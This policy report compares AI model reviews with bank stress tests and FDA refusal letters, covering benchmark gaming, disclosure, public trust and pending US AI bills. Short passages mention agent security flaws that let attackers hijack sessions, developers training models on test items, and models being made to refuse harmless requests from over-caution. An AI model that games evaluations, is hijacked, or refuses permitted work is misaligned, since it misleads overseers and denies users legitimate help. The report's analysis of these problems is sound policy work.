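A held-out test also has to be fairly large to expose gaming. Suppose a model scores 80% on public items and 70% on equally hard secret ones. With 200 items of each kind, luck would produce a gap that big only about 2% of the time. With 50 of each, it would happen about 25% of the time, which is too often to support an accusation of gaming.

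Rotation means replacing test items regularly. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do this by collecting recently released questions and programming problems, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that how informative a score is depends on how old and how exposed the items are, which is a good reason to rotate them. But someone has to keep writing hard questions, and a new set may be harder than the last. The tester can check for this by keeping an old open-weight model and running it on both sets. If that model scores 50% on the old items and 45% on the new ones, a newer model that also drops by 5 points has probably not got worse.

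Allowing only one submission would stop a developer from choosing the best of 27 scores, but a setup mistake could ruin that attempt. The tester could allow a rerun for documented technical faults, and could repeat the test to measure how much scores vary by chance. Singh and colleagues proposed a looser limit, such as three private versions at a time, with every score published and developers unable to withdraw any. In the earlier example, the best of three equally good versions would still gain about 8 points by chance, but readers would see all three scores.

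Of these remedies, logging probably achieves the most for the least effort. A reader who knows that a company tested 27 similar versions, with a standard deviation of 10 points, can subtract about 20 points from the best score. A public log would reveal unreleased products, but a government reviewer could keep the full log confidential until release and then publish the number of attempts and the range of scores. Publishing these figures would also discourage companies from resubmitting the same model until it passes. Hidden questions, such as those China's regulator uses, cannot prevent this on their own.

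Publishing old test items lets outsiders check past results, but the reviewer can then never use those items again. Outsiders can rerun an archived model that predates publication, but a high score from a newer model would prove little. Some items should stay secret even after use, such as questions about making a biological weapon. For those, a reviewer could let a few cleared experts inspect the items and publish their opinion of the test.

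In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every leaderboard to have an "audit trail" that includes audit results, any unstated requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the items. A government could publish most of this for a secret test too. For example, it could report, without revealing the tasks, that auditors had rejected 12 of 200 and that a model's score fell from 64% to 62% when those 12 were excluded.

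## Bank stress tests: publishing or hiding the examiner's model

Bank regulators have argued for years about how much of a test to show the banks that take it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It has long published each bank's results but not its full calculations. It did not promise to publish those until December 2024, under threat of a lawsuit. Economists have also worked out when a regulator does better to hide its calculations, and parts of their theory apply to AI reviews.

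### How the test sets a bank's capital

The Fed first writes a scenario, an imagined recession described by 28 variables such as unemployment and house prices. Its 21 models then estimate what each bank would earn and lose over nine quarters. Since 2020 the result has helped to set how much capital the bank must hold, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The Fed measures capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk, and calculates a "stress capital buffer":

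buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and plans dividends worth 0.5% of those assets. Its capital ratio starts at 12% and falls to 9% in the imagined recession. Its buffer is 3.5%, or $35 billion, on top of the ordinary minimum. If the models had projected a low of 8%, the bank would need another $10 billion, which it could otherwise have paid to shareholders or used to support more lending.

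Before the reform, banks received the scenario by 15 February and the public saw each bank's results in June, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). From 2019 the Fed also published the models' main variables and the losses they projected on some hypothetical loan portfolios. But a bank could not do the full calculation itself, so it struggled to work out how much capital a new line of business would require. Outsiders could not check the Fed's work either. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, complained that little was known about such models' accuracy because regulators keep the details confidential.

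Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, showed that publishing stress test results can stop banks from sharing risks with each other, since few will want to share the risks of a bank that everyone knows is weak. They also found that banks sometimes won't share risks at all without some disclosure.

### A theory of when to hide the model

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, studied a regulator and a bank that can buy either a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only its model's rough estimate. The bank passes if that estimate is above a pass mark it knows in advance. If it fails, it has to swap the risky asset for the safe one and bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price. The bank always prefers the risky asset if that asset would pass the test,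 but society is better off with it only if it is sound.

Let *p* be the bank's chance of passing, *u* its gain if it passes and *c* its cost if it fails. It buys the risky asset only if

*p* × *u* − (1 − *p*) × *c* ≥ 0

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows whether an asset will pass (*p* is either 1 or 0), and it buys whatever will pass, even when it knows the asset is bad. If the regulator hides the estimate, the bank has to judge the chance of passing from what it knows about the asset. Sound assets are more likely to pass, so the bank avoids the worst assets, though it may also avoid some good ones.

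Suppose a sound project earns a bank 2 if it passes and costs the bank 5 if it fails. If the examiner's model wrongly fails 30% of such projects, the bank's expected gain is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.1. A bank that can't see the model drops the project, although it is sound and would probably pass. To avoid an expected loss, the bank needs the chance of passing to be at least 5/7, or about 71%.

Suppose the model passes only 20% of a certain kind of bad portfolio, and the payoffs are the same. A bank that hasn't seen the model would expect to lose 3.6 by trying one (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.6), so it wouldn't. But a bank that has read the model can pick out the portfolios that will pass and earn 2 on each.

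To see which policy is better for everyone else, suppose the bank has ten sound projects and ten bad ones. Society gains 3 from each sound project that goes ahead and loses 6 from each bad one. The strict test passes seven sound projects and two bad ones, while an easier test passes eight sound projects and three bad ones.

| Policy | Sound projects that go ahead | Bad projects that go ahead | Value to society |
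|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test, model published | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Strict test, model hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easier test, model published | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Easier test, model hidden | 8 | 0 | 24 |

If the regulator must use the strict test, it should publish the model, because hiding it would deter the bank from investing in any project. With the easier test, a sound project has an 80% chance of passing and an expected gain of 0.6, so the bank tries all ten. It still expects to lose 2.9 on each bad project, so it avoids those. Leitner and Williams proved that, in their model, a regulator that can set the best pass mark and must choose between full disclosure and none always does better by hiding its estimate.

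That result depends on the banks being fairly similar. Suppose one bank would lose 10 by failing and another only 0.4, and both have the same twenty projects. If the model is hidden, the first bank won't try any of them even under the easier test, because its expected gain on a sound project is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4. The second bank will try all of them even under the strict test, because it expects to gain 0.08 on a bad project. Hiding the model is worth 0 from the first bank and 9 from the second under the strict test, or 0 and 6 under the easier one. Publishing the strict test is worth 9 from each, because the loss from failing doesn't deter a bank that can see whether it will pass. So if banks differ enough and the regulator must use one pass mark for all of them, it should publish.

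The regulator can also reveal part of what it knows. In the example with one bank, it could keep the strict test but warn the bank about the projects that its model rates worst, say one sound project and four bad ones. Seven of the nine remaining sound projects would pass, or 78%, which is enough for the bank to try them. Only two of the six remaining bad ones would pass, so the bank would still avoid those. Society would gain 21, almost as much as with the easier hidden test. If banks are too reckless rather than too cautious, the regulator can instead announce which assets its model rates best. Banks will then take an asset's absence from the list as a bad sign, though they will buy anything that is on the list. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023), the published version, concluded that some disclosure may be best when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when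 capital shortfalls do little damage.

This is a theory, and nobody has used it to calculate how much the Fed should publish. There is some evidence for the over-caution it predicts. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study which suggests that banks cut mortgage lending because they were uncertain about new mortgage rules, though the study concerned rules rather than a stress-test model.

### The lawsuit and the Fed's proposal

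The Fed announced in December 2024 that it would seek comment on its models and try to make the results less volatile. Banking groups, including the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, still sued later that month, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025). They complained that opaque models produced volatile results (Hintze, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agreed in part. She said in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that the Fed had made its promise in order to avoid litigation and should have fixed the problems years earlier.

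The Fed's board voted 6–1 for a detailed proposal in October 2025. Under the plan, described in the staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the Fed would publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, along with the alternatives that staff had considered. The public could comment on the scenario each year, and on any "material" change to the models before it took effect. A change would be material if it moved a single bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or the average by 0.1.

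The Fed also proposed changing its calendar to make gaming harder. It would test banks' holdings as of 30 September instead of 31 December and publish the draft scenario around 15 October, when it would be too late for a bank to improve its result by selling the assets that would lose most in the scenario. For banks with large trading businesses, the Fed would choose the date for testing their trading positions from a whole year instead of five months, so a bank that wanted to look safer than usual on that date would have to guess it. However, the Fed would be testing holdings that were three months older.

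None of this stops a bank from slowly moving into assets whose risks the models underestimate. The Fed acknowledged that this could happen, and that banks might copy its models instead of developing their own and so all miss the same dangers. But it judged that the benefits outweighed these risks, because banks could plan better, outsiders could suggest improvements and people would have more confidence that the test was fair.

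### Barr's objections

Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would buy riskier assets wherever the published models underestimated the risk, and would use temporary hedges that looked good in the test but would be hard to maintain in a real crisis. He pointed out that the Fed had admitted gaming would increase but had not tried to estimate by how much. He also objected that the Fed had published the models while still asking whether publication was a good idea, since it couldn't take them back if the answer turned out to be no.

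His most interesting objection was that public comment could work as a "one-way ratchet". Suppose the models overstate losses on credit cards by $5 billion and understate losses on office buildings by $5 billion, so the total is right. Banks will object to the credit card estimate. If nobody objects to the office estimate and the Fed corrects only the error it hears about, its total will be $5 billion too low. Academics and campaign groups can also comment, but they have less money at stake and fewer staff to read the documentation.

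Barr thought this had started before any comments arrived. By his figures, the proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. Fed staff expected changes to the model that projects banks' income to offset most of the increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because that model would rely partly on the banks' own estimates.

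He also warned that the models would become outdated. The Fed's own analysis gives an example of how this makes a model less useful. It cites a 2015 paper on the failure of the government's stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies that the federal government had to take over in 2008.

### The outcome in 2026

The first year went partly as Barr had feared. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in February that its board had frozen banks' buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) dissented, saying that the comment process had left banks with outdated requirements. The Fed ran the 2026 test anyway. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the largest banks' combined capital fell by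 less than in any test since the 2020 reform. That could mean the banks were stronger or the test was weaker, and Barr had already complained that model changes adopted by the Fed made the test less severe.

The board approved the final rules in September, again by 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They were much like the proposal. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's two latest results when it sets the buffer. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market crashes a year instead of one, and the worse result will count (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). That makes it harder to arrange a trading book around a single scenario. Bowman traced two new provisions to public comments (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*).

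Banking groups welcomed the rules. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official who now works for the campaign group Better Markets, thought the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and use it to look for weaknesses. Banks would then have much less to gain by gaming the test, but the Fed would also lose a way of making riskier banks hold more capital.

### How volatile and predictable the results have been

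Bowman called the year-to-year volatility "unreasonable" but gave no figures for it in her statement. The Fed's best-known number is its forecast that the reforms will cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about 50%. Averaging each bank's results over two years could do this even if the models stayed secret. If a bank's buffer is the average of its two latest results, each new result replaces the one from two years earlier, and the buffer moves by half the difference between them. If each year's result varies independently around the same level, the typical yearly change is exactly half what it would be without averaging. A 50% fall after 2028 would therefore not show that publishing the models had worked.

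Stable results aren't necessarily predictable. A bank whose requirement is always between 3% and 4% may not know why, while a bank that has just doubled its risky lending may be able to predict a jump from 3% to 5% if it can run the Fed's equations itself. A good test of the reform would be to ask banks each spring to forecast their own results, in confidence, and see whether the errors shrink. The Fed has published no such figures.

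Under the old system, a bank could sometimes contest a result it hadn't foreseen. Goldman Sachs won an appeal in 2024, and the Fed's proposal cites that appeal as a source of useful feedback on one of the Fed's models. This slightly weakens Bowman's claim that the test never had a "meaningful appeals process", although one successful appeal doesn't show that the process worked well.

### What carries over to AI reviews

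Over-caution is probably the part of the bank theory that applies best to AI reviews. An AI developer that can't tell how a reviewer will score its model may delay a sound release or make the model refuse harmless requests. As with banks, its caution will depend on how much failure would harm it. A large company can survive having a model offline for 18 days, as Anthropic's Fable 5 was, but a start-up with one product might not. The theory favours publishing the examiner's model when a regulator has to apply one pass mark to companies that differ this much.

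The theory also gives only limited support to secrecy in the American framework. Leitner and Williams compare hiding the regulator's estimate with revealing it, but the bank knows the pass mark in both cases. The closest equivalent in an AI review would be to publish the threshold and hide the test items, whereas the US government hides both. Under Leitner and Williams's assumptions, hiding the estimate works because the bank can still judge its chances of passing, and a developer that doesn't know the threshold is much less able to do that.

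Hiding the estimate also works only if the company knows something that the regulator doesn't. A bank usually knows its own loans better than the Fed does. A developer knows how it trained its model, but it may be as surprised as anyone by what the model can do. If neither side knows whether a model can hack into a power station, hiding the test from the developer won't help it decide which models to hold back.

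AI reviewers could copy the Fed's timing. A developer could hand over the exact model it plans to release, and the reviewer could publish some of the tasks only afterwards. The developer couldn't train that version on the published tasks, but it could train the next version on them.

Bank stress tests and AI reviews differ most in how they can be gamed. A bank that reads the Fed's equations can exploit them only where they measure risk incorrectly, and it has to buy or sell real assets to do so. If the equations were perfect, the bank could improve its result only by becoming safer. But a developer can train a model on known test items, as developers have done with public leaderboards, which would make even a perfectly designed test unreliable. The case for publishing is therefore much stronger for an AI review's general method and threshold than for its test items.

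AI tests also go out of date much faster than bank stress tests. The Fed proposed its changes in October 2025 and won't calculate new buffers until 2027. A test of hacking skills could become useless in that time, since the best models outgrew one of Britain's simulated company networks within months. If an AI reviewer had to take comments on every new task, its tests would always be behind the current dangers. It could instead replace tasks whenever it needed to and take comments once a year on things that change slowly, such as how many attempts a model gets, what counts as success and how scores relate to the threshold.

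Finally, some questions about biological weapons could help people cause harm, unlike the Fed's loss rate for credit cards, so reviewers would have to keep those questions secret even if no developer tried to game a test.

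## Drug refusal letters and the evidence on openness and public trust

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes plenty of guidance on how companies should test new drugs, but for decades it kept its reasons for refusing a particular drug confidential. The company received a letter explaining the refusal and could choose how much of it to make public. FDA researchers later compared the letters with the companies' announcements. Their results give a rare measure of how much the public learns about a government review when it relies mainly on the developer for information.

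### What companies left out

The FDA sends a "complete response letter" when it has finished its review and cannot approve the application as it stands. The letter lists the faults, such as weak evidence that the drug works or problems at a factory, and may suggest how to fix them. The FDA later approves some of these drugs. According to the consumer group CSPI (2026), the agency long held that publishing a letter would reveal that the company had applied, which it treated as confidential. The European regulator, by contrast, had to publish its reasons, as *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (Clinical Informatics News, 2015) noted.

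In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, published in the medical journal BMJ, Lurie and colleagues (2015) examined 61 letters that the FDA sent between August 2008 and June 2013. They split each letter and press release into statements, sorted the statements into seven subjects and looked for matches between the letters and the press releases.

| What the FDA wrote | Number | Matched in a press release |
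|---|---|---|
| All reasons for refusal | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Reasons about whether the drug worked | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Reasons about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among patients who took the drug | 7 | 1 (14%) |

BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reports that 18% of the 61 letters had no press release and another 21% had a release that matched nothing the FDA had written. Someone relying on press releases would therefore have learned none of the agency's reasons for 24 of the letters.

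The 14% figure makes companies look a little worse than they were. The average letter gave 11 reasons, so a company that announced only the most important one would have scored 9%. The figures for new trials and deaths are better evidence because those details are clearly important. A new trial can take years, and 13 of the 32 companies told to run one didn't mention it. Lurie and his colleagues worked for the FDA, and he later became president of CSPI, which has called for more openness at the agency. Someone with no stake might have judged a few of the matches differently, but probably not enough to change the result.

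Companies disclosed even less at an earlier stage. The FDA sometimes sends a "refuse-to-file" letter when an application is too incomplete to review. A later study by the agency, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021), found that companies had disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them. The researchers counted even a general or partial mention as disclosure.

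### Publication since July 2025

An FDA task force proposed publishing refusal letters in 2010, but companies objected that the letters contained business secrets. Scott Gottlieb, who later ran the agency, said the real obstacle was the staff time needed to black out confidential passages, according to *An Incomplete Response* (2026), a Life Science Leader column by an advocate of publication.

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 drug refusal letters. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said in the announcement that drug developers had been "playing a guessing game" and wanted predictability. This first batch gave developers little new information, because all the letters concerned drugs that had since won approval and most were already on the agency's website, as Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*. The bigger change came in September,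 when the agency released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly.

The agency blacks out trade secrets and personal information. According to the law firm Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), it removes many details about manufacturing but usually far fewer about clinical trials, and it leaves in the names of the company and the drug.

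The policy has been unpredictable since then. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to give companies notice before publication and a chance to propose redactions. The agency quietly stopped publishing, confirmed the pause in July and released 14 more letters within days. It then proposed a rule that would give the commissioner formal power to release them, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA plans to release more drug rejection letters* (2026). On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looked like another pause. But by 2 December the agency had posted two letters it had sent that November, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026). A company that received a refusal in May could not have known when, or whether, its investors would read the letter.

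The petitioner had a reasonable point about notice. The FDA already consults companies before it releases their documents under the Freedom of Information Act, as FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update* (2026) explains, but it has been redacting these letters without asking them. An agency that does this may publish a real secret by mistake. Consultation needs a firm deadline, though, because a company with bad news has a reason to reply slowly.

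### Effects on drug companies

Corcept Therapeutics is the clearest example of what publishing a refusal letter can do. The FDA refused the company's hormone drug relacorilant at the end of December 2025. Corcept said it was "surprised and disappointed", and its shares lost half their value. A month later the agency published the letter, in which it wrote that it had told Corcept "on several occasions" before the application that it was worried about the evidence (FDA, 2026). The shares fell another 16% on 30 January, according to *Corcept shares tumble after FDA letter reveals warnings before drug rejection* (Choudhury, 2026). Investors then sued, and BLB&G's *Initial Complaint* (2026) compares the letter with the company's own statements.

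Readers can also use the letter to check press reports. Reuters reported that the FDA had warned Corcept not to apply, but the passages quoted in the lawsuit are milder. The agency had expressed concerns and told the company to expect "significant review issues" if it went ahead. A company could still honestly hope for approval after hearing that, but it could not easily claim to be surprised by a refusal.

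Other drug developers planning a similar trial can also learn that a subgroup as small as Corcept's, with as much missing data, won't persuade the FDA. Corcept had pointed to a subgroup of 33 patients, but its analysis included only 21 of them because so much data was missing. When FDA staff filled in the missing blood pressure readings by their own method, the drug lowered pressure by 4.9 points more than a placebo did. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 5.6, so the drug might have worked very well or not at all. *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?* calls refusals "prediction failures", cases where a company thought it knew what the FDA wanted and was wrong. In those cases, the published guidance had not been enough.

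Publishing a refusal letter does much more to make the review predictable for the next applicant than for the refused company, which gets the letter either way.

There are signs that companies have become more open. Disc Medicine published its own refusal letter in February 2026 when it announced the news. Debevoise now advises companies to assume that every letter will become public and to write their announcements accordingly. In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* (2026), Ritu Baral, an analyst who follows drug companies for investors, said her impression was that companies were disclosing more, but she had yet to see a formal study of the effect. Repeating the BMJ study on letters sent since September 2025 could settle the question with fairly little effort. If companies now disclosed 40% of the reasons for refusal, it would be hard to attribute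 the change to anything but the policy.

It may take years to learn whether companies now submit better applications, because a trial that starts today may not reach the FDA until then. Publication could also make the letters worse. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that he expects the FDA to write its letters differently now that they are public, and he thinks both sides will adapt. The risk is that a reviewer who used to write "this trial was badly designed, run it again with twice the patients" will send a vaguer letter vetted by lawyers, and the company will have to guess what the agency wants. Eva Temkin, a lawyer who thinks the FDA is breaking its own rules, also warned that publication could hinder discussion with companies (RAPS's *Expert* (2026)).

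### Developers' accounts of government AI tests

The American testing centre no longer publishes separate reports on American AI models, so much of what the public knows about its work on these models comes from their developers. For example, the public learned of the centre's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic.

Companies vary in how much they disclose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, has a short section on outside assessments. It names the American and British government institutes that tested the model and the kinds of catastrophic risk they tested for, which sounds reassuring, but it doesn't give their findings, so readers can't tell whether the institutes had concerns.

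OpenAI was more forthcoming in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, a September 2025 post. It said the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. When combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take over the session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also mentioned more than a dozen reports of weaknesses from the British institute.

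So a developer will sometimes publish findings that look bad. But a serious flaw repaired in a day reflects quite well on the developer, and readers can't tell whether there was a third flaw that took four months to repair. They also can't check what the centre thought of the repair. Readers can check more in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, because the British institute published its own account of the test and its limits. If Anthropic described that test as proof that the model could break into a bank, anyone could use the institute's account to correct the claim.

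We can't infer from the drug figures that AI companies leave out 86% of what testers find. A refused drug stays off the market, so people know something went wrong, whereas an AI model usually goes on sale after the test, and its developer may have nothing to explain. A publicly traded drug company also risks a lawsuit if it misleads investors about a refusal. That should make it more careful than a privately owned AI company, so it's discouraging that drug companies still left out so much. But AI companies have a better reason to leave out some findings, such as the details of a jailbreak they haven't fixed.

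The testing centre could measure the problem itself, as the FDA did, because its staff have both their own findings and the developers' published reports. For the models they evaluated that are now on sale, they could count how many findings the developers mentioned and publish the totals without naming a company or describing a weakness. The public could use a total such as "Developers disclosed 30 of our 200 findings" to judge how far to rely on system cards, and publishing it would not help attackers.

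### Whether openness makes people trust a reviewer

In FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), a senior official calls openness an essential part of rebuilding public trust. The Cato Institute similarly links openness to trust when it complains that nobody can trust a secret AI review. Researchers have tested whether openness increases trust, mostly by showing people different amounts of information about a government decision and then asking how much they trust the government.

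*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, Wang and Guan's meta-analysis of earlier studies, found that transparency and trust are, on average, only modestly correlated. Part of that correlation may exist because trust leads people to see their government as open. People who already like their government will tend to say yes when a survey asks whether it is open and whether they trust it.

Experiments avoid this problem because participants are randomly assigned what they see. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) ran matching sets of three experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea for *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*. Transparency had little effect on trust in either country and sometimes lowered it, more strongly in South Korea. They suggested that cultural differences, such as attitudes to authority, might explain why the results differed. A simpler explanation,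 which could also apply in both countries, is that people who imagine that officials know exactly what they are doing may be disappointed by an honest account of how they reached a decision.

What officials disclose matters as well. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2014) compared letting the public watch a decision being made with explaining it carefully afterwards. The researchers found that an explanation could make a decision seem more legitimate even if the decision-makers had met behind closed doors. This helps AI reviewers, because reasons are much safer to publish than test items. It also means that a persuasive explanation could lead people to accept a bad decision.

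The experiment closest to an AI safety review concerned COVID-19 vaccines. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine or specific ones that disclosed good or bad features. People who read about a vaccine's bad features were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

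If AI works the same way, a testing centre that published "this model helped with 6 of our 10 attack tasks" would lose the developer some customers and gain some trust for itself. The developer and the reviewer would then want different things from the report, which matters a good deal when the developer can refuse to be tested. But health authorities were trying to persuade people to use the product, so people had reason to believe them when they admitted its faults. An AI tester has no product to sell, so reporting bad news might earn it less trust, particularly if the news is about a foreign company's model.

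All of these studies measure whether people trust an institution, but not whether it deserves their trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust* (2002) that the aim should be to place trust in people and institutions that are trustworthy, meaning honest, competent and reliable. Suppose one testing centre finds nine out of ten serious weaknesses and 30% of the public trusts it, while another finds two out of ten and 70% trust it. A campaign that raised trust in the second centre to 80% would count as a success by the measure used in most of these experiments, even though it would leave people worse off.

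Openness can make a reviewer more trustworthy even if the public never reads its reports, because testers who know that outside experts will examine their work have a reason to check it carefully. Openness can also reduce trust in the reviewer for a while if the experts find mistakes. A fall in trust after publication might therefore be a sign that the system is working properly.

### What polls on AI testing asked

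Polls suggest that Americans want AI tested but are less sure who should test it. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. Eighty percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, to developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules. When asked who should carry out safety tests, 72% chose independent experts.

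The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The figures are too close, and the questions too different, to show which the public trusts more. Regulating AI well is also harder than testing it, so people who doubt that Congress can regulate it might still trust a laboratory to test it.

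Both polls are dated. Pew asked its questions in the month the first American testing agreements were announced, and Gallup asked before the centre became CAISI. Neither poll could measure reactions to the shutdown of Fable 5 or the unpublished framework, and few respondents can have had a particular testing office in mind.

More importantly, these polls can't show how disclosure affects trust, because they recorded opinions at one point in time and didn't give some people more information than others. We can also learn little about openness from the popularity of independent experts, since both they and government offices can either publish results or keep them secret. A new poll showing lower trust after the events of 2026 wouldn't settle the question either, because people would be reacting to the shutdown, the break-ins and everything else they had read about AI that year.

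A better test would be an experiment with two reviews of an imaginary model, one careful and one with an obvious fault, such as calling the model safe after testing it on only 5 tasks. Researchers would show each person one review, either as a bare verdict or with its methods and results, and ask how far they would rely on it. People who saw only the verdict should trust both reviews equally. If the extra detail raised trust in the careful review and lowered it in the careless one, openness would be helping people to judge. If it raised trust in both equally, readers would just be impressed by the document's length.

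## Bills in Congress and proposals for a more open US review

Congress could put the rules for reviewing AI models into public law, so developers would no longer have to rely on their memories of a White House briefing. By early December 2026, its members had put forward three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bills differ over who writes the safety criteria, who runs the tests and whether developers must wait for permission. None has passed, and any still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

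### The three bills

The first bill was the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would have overridden some state safeguards, a provision that had already drawn opposition in an earlier draft, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

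Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and their draft text on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Targeted News Service carried the release of the draft text and Schiff's announcement. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three current proposals.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
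|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | July bill sent to House committees; Trahan has since revised it | Announced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft of 2 December |
| Who sets the criteria | Each developer, within minimum rules from the Commerce Department | A new Commerce regulator sets up the evaluations | The government sets safety standards |
| Who checks the models | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
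| What a developer needs before release | A published report on the model | Government approval | A model that meets the standards |
| How the government can block a model | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | By refusing approval | Order from the Commerce Secretary |

Under MONITOR, developers couldn't release a model without approval, a basic procedure they would find easy to understand. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A written licensing law would be better than an unwritten one, though developers would still need to know what earns approval. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies who would evaluate risks, report them and "ensure transparency". Monitors could evaluate risks and report them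 only to officials, so the public would gain from them only if the law also required publication.

### What developers would publish under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed example of how an American law might divide information between officials and the public. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report by the day of release, including the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to publish its safety framework and the thresholds in it. Every year it would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed the framework, then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

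A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that this organisation would judge whether the company's safety practices were adequate, while the ordinary auditor would check only compliance. California's SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

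The bill would give the verification organisation a fairly imprecise standard. It treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose two assessors agree that a model will bring $200 billion of benefits and that the worst disaster would cost $10 trillion. One puts the chance of disaster at 1%, an expected loss of $100 billion, and passes the model. The other puts it at 3%, an expected loss of $300 billion, and fails it. Both have applied the published criterion correctly, so a developer who read the law carefully might still not know which verdict to expect.

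Companies could redact trade secrets, details of their safeguards and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As in California, they would have to explain each redaction, but they would also have to send the Commerce Department the full text. They could delay publishing a model's report while only confidential partners had the model, as long as officials got the report on time.

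The bill's rules on accidents also go further than California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", and losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold, would probably have qualified. Officials would have to review every incident report from a developer, as well as the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. The public would get only anonymised incident totals, once a year from 2028.

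Disputes over the meaning of "critical" could weaken this part of the bill. Commenting on an earlier OpenAI proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after that law passed, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

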